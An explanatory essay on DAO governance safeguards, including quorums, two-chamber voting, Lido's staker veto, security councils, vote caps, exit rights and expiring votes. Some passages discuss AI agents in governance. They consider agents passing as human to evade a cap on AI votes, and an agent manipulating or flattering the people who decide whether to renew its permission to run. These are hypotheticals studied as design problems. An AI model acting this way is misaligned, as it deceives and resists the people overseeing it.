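A quorum sets the minimum number of votes a proposal needs to pass, even when nobody opposes it. In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg drained the lending platform Mango Markets, then asked its DAO to let him keep $70 million and to promise not to pursue criminal charges. He voted for his own proposal with over 33 million stolen tokens. The law firm McMillan reports that the proposal needed about 100 million votes to reach quorum and fell 66.7 million short.

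That protection can weaken when the quorum is a fixed number of tokens. Indexed Finance required 400,000 tokens regardless of their price. As the price fell, votes became cheaper, but the treasury also held other assets that didn't lose value with the token. A DAO could raise its quorum when its token's price falls, but members might then be unable to pass anything.

Suppose a DAO's regular voters hold 6% of its tokens. AI agents under one operator hold 2.5%, and the other regular voters hold 3.5%. Only votes in favor count toward the quorum.

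| Quorum | Tokens an attacker needs if nobody else votes | Can the others pass a proposal without the agents? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Yes, with 57% of their votes |
| 3% | 3% | Yes, with 86% of their votes |
| 4% | 4% | No |

Doubling the quorum from 2% to 4% doubles the cost of an unopposed attack, but it also lets the agents' operator block every proposal by keeping the agents from voting, without having to explain why.

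Curve shows how a high quorum can let one voter pass proposals alone and, in practice, block them by not voting. Its most common type of proposal needs votes in favor from 30% of all locked votes and at least 51% of the votes cast. With 53% of locked votes, Convex could pass such a proposal even if everyone else voted against it. If Convex didn't vote, the others would need 30 of the remaining 47 percentage points, or 64% of all the votes outside Convex. In Lloyd and colleagues' data, an average of only 24 addresses voted on these proposals, although more than 9,500 had locked tokens.

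Convex may split its votes between the two sides, because it bases them on the percentages its own members choose, according to Convex Finance's *Governance and Voting*. If its members split 60–40 in favor and Convex passes on that split exactly, it contributes 31.8 points in favor and 21.2 against. That is enough for quorum, but Curve's other voters decide the result.

AI agents that always vote would make quorums easier to reach. But members may then raise the quorum to match the higher turnout, which could leave them unable to pass anything without the agents. Agents can stop voting, as Event Horizon's did in Arbitrum. If a DAO relies on agents to reach its quorum and their operator shuts them down, the remaining members may not have enough votes even to lower the quorum.

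## Second chambers, vetoes, caps and exit rights

Lock-ups, delays and quorums make a vote harder to capture. A DAO can also limit the winner's power by requiring a second group to agree, letting the people affected by a decision block it, capping the votes one party can use, or letting the losers leave with their share of the money.

### Two chambers with different rules

In a two-chamber system, a proposal passes only if two groups that count votes differently both approve it. Bennett and colleagues suggest pairing a chamber that uses quadratic voting with one that counts tokens. An attacker can win the quadratic chamber with fewer tokens by splitting them among many accounts, but splitting adds no votes in the token chamber, where votes are proportional to tokens.

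This protects a DAO from an attacker with little money but barely protects it from a whale. The table uses the study's estimates for Uniswap. The last row adds a chamber in which each verified person has one vote, assuming that 2,000 people oppose the proposal and that an attacker can buy credentials for $30 each.

| What a proposal must pass | Cost for someone who owns no tokens | Extra cost for a whale with $302.6 million of tokens |
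|---|---|---|
| Token vote | $302.6 million | None |
| Quadratic vote | $74,900 | Under $5 |
| Both of these | About $302.6 million | Under $5 |
| Token vote and vote of verified people | About $302.7 million | $60,030 |

The whale's extra cost is low because it needs only 17 accounts, at about 28 cents each, to match all the other votes in the quadratic chamber. If counting each delegate as one holder understated the opposing votes by a factor of 20, the whale would need about 400 times as many accounts, but they would still cost less than $2,000.

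A second chamber can restrain a whale only if it counts something that tokens and extra accounts don't provide. Verified people are one option, though $60,030 isn't much of an obstacle for someone with $302.6 million. The chambers must also be independent in practice. If most verified people and most large delegates used AI agents that ran on the same model, one mistake could decide the vote in both chambers.

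### The European Union's double majority

The Council of the European Union, where national governments vote on EU laws, has counted votes by both member state and population since November 2014. A proposal from the European Commission usually needs the support of 55% of member states, currently 15 of 27, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population.

The 15 smallest EU states have only about 14% of the population, so they can't pass anything alone. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the population but only three of the 27 votes in the count of states. They can't block a proposal alone either, because blocking on population takes at least four states.

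EU governments tested the rule in January 2026, when they voted on a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland voted against, and Belgium abstained, which has the same effect. Together the six had about 31% of the EU's population, but blocking the agreement required more than 35%. Italy, with about 13%, had held back its support in December but voted in favor. Without Italy's vote, the agreement would have failed despite the support of 20 other states.

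If Germany's 16 federal states were separate EU members, together they would have 16 of 42 votes in the count of states instead of one of 27, but their share of the population would still be about 19%. Germany can't make this split on its own because every existing member must approve a new one, whereas a DAO has no such control over new accounts.

### Optimism's Citizens' House

Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, tried a second chamber for several years. Holders of its OP token vote in the Token House, mostly through delegates. According to Optimism's *Citizens' House Overview*, members of the Citizens' House had one vote each, and one of that chamber's goals was to guard against capture of the Token House. From 2025 it represented apps, end users and blockchains that use Optimism's software.

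The houses originally voted one after the other. In July 2025, citizens had a week to veto any upgrade that the Token House had approved, according to Optimism's *Special Voting Cycle Roundup#39b*. That summer, Optimism switched to treating upgrades as approved unless enough voters objected, according to *Optimism Gov Summary*. Optimism also stopped paying delegates to vote and dissolved its Anticapture Commission, a body set up to watch for any group gaining too much power in the Token House.

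Some decisions later combined the two houses' votes into one total. In a joint vote recorded by Optimism (2025), delegates counted for half of the total, and blockchains, apps and users for a sixth each. This is a weaker safeguard than requiring each house to agree, because someone who controlled all the delegates' votes would already have half the total.

The citizens' veto never faced a serious test under the new system. In the six joint votes on upgrades that Agora lists, opponents needed 17% to defeat an upgrade and never got more than 3.57%. The upgrades may have been uncontroversial, so these votes don't show whether citizens would have stopped a harmful one.

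On June 3, 2026, the Optimism Foundation's *Governance Update #12* announced an indefinite pause of the Citizens' House. The foundation said participation was low and falling. It also argued that businesses using Optimism's software had other ways to protect themselves, such as declining an upgrade or running the software on their own servers. That argument is reasonable for a company with engineers but much weaker for an ordinary user.

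The foundation had already decided on the pause when it announced it. In July, the Token House voted alone to dissolve three councils, including the Developer Advisory Board, which reviewed upgrades. The Optimism Foundation's *Council Dissolution Proposal* argued that advances in AI had made the board less necessary, because delegates without technical training could now understand upgrades. L2BEAT, also a delegate at Optimism, abstained. It warned that Optimism was giving up checks and balances for convenience, but thought a board couldn't work without the foundation's support.

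Agora's records show that voting in the Token House also fell. Most ordinary proposals drew about 50 million votes in 2025, while those in July 2026 drew 22 to 24 million.

In August the foundation asked for control of 546.9 million OP, worth about $49 million, which Optimism had reserved for future airdrops. With minutes left, the proposal was losing, 9.2 million votes to 10.9 million. Then one development team cast about 8.5 million votes in favor, and the proposal passed with 62% of the vote. In *Late Vote Flips Optimism's Airdrop Pot into an Enterprise Fund*, Castro (2026) values the tokens behind the team's votes at about $797,000, less than 2% of the reserve's value. The team says all the money for its work comes from Optimism's own community funds, according to The Defiant's *Optimism Redirects $49.7 Million Airdrop Reserve After Late Deciding Vote*.

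The team argued that the money would help Optimism win business customers, and it may be right. It is unclear whether the Citizens' House would have voted on this proposal, though its powers had included approving budgets. After the vote, the Optimism Foundation said in *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund* that it would keep the terms of individual deals private and report totals once a year.

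Optimism's experience shows that a second chamber can't protect anyone if an outside organization can suspend it, a weakness that the cost of an attack doesn't measure. To be a reliable safeguard, the chamber would need a veto over its own suspension, written into the code that executes proposals.

### A veto for the users

Lido gives a veto to its depositors, whose money is at risk. They deposit ether and receive a token called stETH, which represents their deposit and its rewards. Holders of a different token, LDO, govern the service and could vote for a change that harms depositors, many of whom own no LDO.

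LDO holders voted in 2025 to adopt a system called Dual Governance. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* explains that only LDO holders can make proposals or vote for them, but stETH holders can now object by locking their tokens in a contract. The process has four steps:

1. A proposal that LDO holders have approved normally waits three days before anyone can execute it.
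2. If objectors lock 1% of the ether deposited with Lido, the wait rises to at least five days. It gets longer as more people join, up to 45 days.
3. During the wait, LDO holders can cancel the proposal, and the objectors can then take back their stETH.
4. If objectors lock 10%, they trigger a "rage quit." The DAO can't execute proposals until the objectors have withdrawn their ether.

The thresholds come from Lido DAO's *LIP-28*, which says the wait grows in proportion to the amount locked. If that growth is linear between the two thresholds, objectors who lock 5.5% would delay a proposal by 25 days. If users have deposited 9 million ether, objectors would need to lock 90,000 to start the longer wait and 900,000 to force a rage quit.

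*Dual Governance*, an analysis on Lido's research forum, says the design should let stakers credibly threaten to leave while giving both sides time to negotiate. The threat is credible because objectors have to commit their own deposits. They don't need to outvote anyone, so someone who holds most of the LDO, Lido's voting token, can't defeat them by buying more.

But stakers may prefer to withdraw without supporting the veto. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* says users can get an earlier place in the queue by requesting a withdrawal themselves. They can still support the veto by locking their claim to that withdrawal, but if a rage quit follows, they must wait another 60 to 180 days for the money. Someone who only withdraws avoids that wait and still benefits if others block the proposal, so too few people will object if everyone reasons this way.

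The veto can also cause problems when nothing is wrong. Anyone with 1% of the deposits can delay all of the DAO's decisions, including useful ones. Exchanges and lending programs hold stETH for many customers, and they could use those tokens to object or, more likely, leave them unused. A Lido committee can break some deadlocks, but this makes the system safer only if the committee's members are trustworthy.

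Stakers don't appear to have used the veto against a contested proposal yet. Nobody knows whether 10% of them would act in time, or how well the withdrawals would work in a panic. AI agents could help by watching proposals and locking their owners' stETH automatically. But if many agents misread the same harmless proposal, they could freeze the DAO.

### Security councils

A security council is a small group that can act faster than a vote of all token holders. It usually approves urgent repairs and can often block harmful proposals. It is also a risk, because whoever controls the council no longer needs to win votes.

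Optimism's Security Council has become more powerful as other bodies have closed. In *Petition*, getty.gfxlabs.eth called for faster decentralization and complained that neither of Optimism's houses could execute code and that governance didn't control its own voting contract. The Optimism Foundation's *Governor Upgrade Proposal* later made the Security Council that contract's administrator. This made voters less dependent on the foundation but put a small committee in charge of the contract that counts their votes.

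The council has 13 signers and a lead. L2BEAT reports a proposed budget of 30,000 OP per member per month, or 5.04 million OP a year. At the August price of about 9 cents, each member would get roughly $2,700 a month. That isn't much for helping to guard a large network, and a fairly small bribe could exceed it. Members' reputations probably protect the council better than their pay does.

Elections meant to keep a council accountable also let a group that controls the token vote take over the council. Many DAOs slow this down by electing only part of the council at a time. On Arbitrum, each election fills six of the twelve seats. A group that won all six could block emergency repairs, but it would need to win three more seats at the next election to make those repairs on its own.

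In July 2026, Arbitrum's delegates considered a plan, described by L2BEAT, to extend members' terms from one year to two, with one election a year. An attacker would then have to wait a year between elections instead of six months, but voters would also need longer to replace bad members. An earlier version let current members skip the first round of an election, but the plan's supporters dropped this after delegates objected.

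Optimism has considered moving away from ordinary elections by having the council's lead propose members, subject to a veto by the Token House. Agora shows 10.21 million OP in favor and 4.58 million against in a vote on this change later in 2026. Such a system makes it harder for a hostile bloc to fill the seats, but it gives one person great influence over who controls the network's emergency powers.

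A council's powers can also have an end date. The Ethereum Name Service created a council in 2024 that could cancel harmful proposals but couldn't make any of its own, and limited its power to two years. The limit prevents a temporary safeguard from becoming permanent by default, but attackers can also see when the protection is due to end and wait until then.

### Caps on votes

The simplest way to limit a large holder is to cap the votes that one account can cast. With a cap of 10,000 votes, someone with a million tokens in one account loses 99% of their votes, but they can get them back by dividing the tokens among 100 accounts. If the fee is 0.01 tokens per account, the split costs one token. Changing the cap would not solve the problem, because Bennett and colleagues' proof about splitting applies to every rule based on account balances.

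A cap can work if the group knows who its members are. A German law once limited each Volkswagen shareholder to 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned. The company could apply the limit because large shareholders couldn't easily pose as many small ones. The cap lasted for decades. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law unfairly discouraged foreign investors, and Germany removed the cap the following year.

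#### A limit for AI agents

Xia and colleagues propose capping the combined voting power of all AI agents at a chosen fraction of the total. They note that no DAO enforces such a limit.

The paper leaves the size of the limit open and doesn't give a method for applying it. One way would be to reduce the weight of every AI vote when the agents have too many. If humans cast H votes, agents cast A votes and the limit is a fraction L, each AI vote would count as

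L × H ÷ ((1 − L) × A).

Suppose humans cast 60 million votes and agents cast 140 million. If the agents' combined share were capped at 25%, each agent's vote would count as one seventh of a vote, giving agents 20 million votes out of 80 million.

The calculation depends on knowing which voters are agents. An agent that passes as human keeps its full weight and increases the apparent number of human votes, which raises the limit for agents that are honest about being agents.

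| Share of AI votes that pass as human | Actual AI share of the result |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| One tenth | 39% |
| Half | 65% |
| All | 70% |

Hiding just a tenth of the AI votes would take the agents well over the limit, so the rule would give dishonest operators an advantage over honest ones. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the limit requires reliable identity checks, which no current standard provides.

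Even perfect identity checks would not settle how to count the vote of someone who asks an AI agent how to vote and then signs the transaction themselves. If it counts as a human vote, an AI company could influence most of the votes without reaching the limit. If it counts as an AI vote, the DAO would have to find out how each member decided.

Arbitrum has so far taken an easier approach, and only for discussions. L2BEAT describes a proposed policy under which AI would be welcome for research, translation and summaries, but people would be responsible for whatever they post. Moderators could remove repetitive or low-value posts whether or not a person wrote them, so they wouldn't have to detect AI. The policy wouldn't limit anyone's votes.

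### Separating powers among agents

A group could let AI agents vote freely but restrict what their votes can decide. In AgentCity, a system designed by Ruan and Zhang, agents make rules for their shared work, ordinary software carries them out, and humans settle disputes and impose penalties. Ruan and Zhang argue that people can't inspect how an agent thinks but can read the rules it produces, because those rules are programs on a public blockchain.

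The system has three levels of rules. Only humans can change the basic rules at the top. The second level sets out procedures, and agents write the third level for particular tasks. Before a new rule takes effect, the system checks that it complies with the levels above it. If the software later detects suspicious work, it can freeze the task without waiting for a human.

Each agent is linked to a human owner, who bears the consequences of what it does. Ruan and Zhang expect the whole group to behave well if most owners keep their own agents in line, but a thousand agents could each do what their owner wants and together use up a resource that all the owners need.

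Ruan and Zhang's preregistered experiment is designed to test this kind of situation by putting between 50 and 1,000 agents in a simulated economy with a limited pool of resources. They examine whether agents divide up the work, make useful rules and serve both their owners and the group, and whether the system still works as the number of agents grows.

The AgentCity paper compares its results with experiments on people by the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues. Groups sharing a resource achieved 37% of the possible benefit when they couldn't communicate, and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and agree on their own penalties. These are useful benchmarks for cooperation, but a simulation doesn't show what would happen if someone could make millions by finding a flaw in the rules, and no large DAO has used AgentCity to govern its treasury.

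The design also relies on a few "clerk" agents, which register members, run discussions, inspect the process and turn agreements into code. Clerks can't vote or own a stake, but one could still change the outcome by writing code that differs slightly from what the voters agreed. Ruan and Zhang leave how to reduce the need to trust clerks to future work.

### Leaving with a share of the funds

An exit right lets members who lose a vote leave with their share of the treasury. Suppose a DAO has $10 million in its treasury, and its tokens are worth the same in total. An attacker buys 51% of the tokens for $5.1 million and passes a proposal to take the whole treasury. The attacker's gain depends on how many of the other members leave before the proposal executes.

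| Other members who leave in time | Money left for the attacker | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| All | $5.1 million | None |
| Half | $7.55 million | $2.45 million |
| None | $10 million | $4.9 million |

If everyone leaves, the attacker gets back only what they paid. The exit right protects members completely, but only if they are active. An AI agent could make a big difference for inactive members, because it would only have to notice that its owner's money is in danger, not judge what the DAO should do instead.

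The largest test of an exit right took place in September 2023 at Nouns, a DAO that sells one digital artwork a day. Each artwork, called a Noun, carries one vote, and the proceeds go into a common treasury. Some owners disliked how the DAO was spending the money. Others had bought Nouns for less than each Noun's share of the treasury and wanted to collect the difference.

Owners who wanted to leave could place their Nouns in a holding contract. Once the contract held 20% of all Nouns, they could start a split. Other owners then had seven days to join, during which the original DAO couldn't execute proposals. The group that left received a new DAO with a proportional share of the treasury, from which its members could withdraw their money.

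Owners of 472 Nouns, about 56% of the total, joined the split. They took about 16,757 ether, or 35.5 per Noun, then worth roughly $27 million in total. Someone who had bought a Noun for 30 ether could make 5.5 ether by leaving, whatever they thought of the DAO's decisions.

The people who stayed still had about 35.5 ether per Noun, but the DAO had less than half its former treasury to spend on the projects they had stayed for. Each later split also gave them a reason to keep spending low, or to spend quickly before more people left.

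Members who stay can lose money when others leave a DAO that has unpaid commitments. Suppose 100 members share $10 million, of which they have promised $2 million to contractors. Each member's share is worth $80,000 after the debt. If 56 of them leave with $100,000 each, the other 44 have $4.4 million and still owe $2 million, so their shares are worth about $54,500 each. A fair exit rule has to subtract such debts first, which is difficult when nobody knows how much the DAO will owe.

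#### Who can't leave

Many of the people a vote affects have no exit right. Most DAOs don't offer one. An unhappy Uniswap member, for example, can sell UNI but can't claim part of the treasury. By the time they sell, the price may already reflect the damage. Members who have locked their tokens have to wait, and those who keep tokens on an exchange depend on the exchange to act for them.

People who own no tokens can't take anything from the treasury. Some, such as Lido's depositors, can leave by withdrawing their own money from the service, but others have nothing to withdraw. A developer whose business depends on a DAO's software can't take customers along when leaving, and someone who was counting on a future airdrop at Optimism had no share to claim when the Token House gave the reserve another purpose.

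A group that manages something indivisible can't offer much of an exit. Members of a housing cooperative, for example, can't each take part of the building with them. Exit works best for a pool of money, which is what attackers usually want from a DAO, but it gives little protection against bad rules.

### Votes that expire

Lent votes usually stay with a delegate until their owner takes them back, which an owner who has lost interest may never do. The votes could instead return automatically after a set time unless the owner renews the loan. Arbitrum's loan to Event Horizon had such a limit, so ending it didn't require another vote.

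MakerDAO's early delegate contracts also expired after a year, so token holders had to delegate again. It is unclear how much this changed who held the votes, and expiry could even concentrate voting power further. For example, a delegate might have 4 million votes from one whale and 6 million from a thousand small holders. If the whale renews but only 40% of the small holders' votes are delegated again, the delegate has 6.4 million votes, and the whale's share rises from 40% to 62.5%. With fewer votes delegated, the DAO might also struggle to reach its quorum.

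Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, apply the same principle to an AI agent's permission to run. In their model, the agent has no vote. In each period, verified people spend a special currency to support or oppose it, and the quadratic funding formula scores each side's contributions. If support doesn't exceed opposition by a set margin, the agent gets no computing power for the next period. Starting an agent requires at least as large a margin as keeping one running.

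In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters score (5 × √4)² = 100 and the opponent scores 36, so the agent can run, although the opponent contributed more than the supporters combined. If the opponent could pose as nine people contributing 4 units each, the opponent would score (9 × √4)² = 324 and shut the agent down. The model therefore needs the same identity checks as quadratic voting.

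Nobody has tested the mechanism on a working agent. Chandra and colleagues exclude from it agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, because a vote at the end of the period would come too late to prevent the harm. They say the main unsolved problem is that the agent might manipulate the people who decide whether to renew it. An agent that behaves well just before each vote, or tells its users what they want to hear, could keep its permission for years.

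A person also has to do the renewing, because an expiry date does nothing if an AI agent can renew its own authority. A DAO could require the owner to pass a liveness check once a year, which would be far less work than appearing for every vote. Some owners would approve the renewal without looking at how their agent had voted, but agents whose owners had died, lost their keys or forgotten about them would at least lose their votes.
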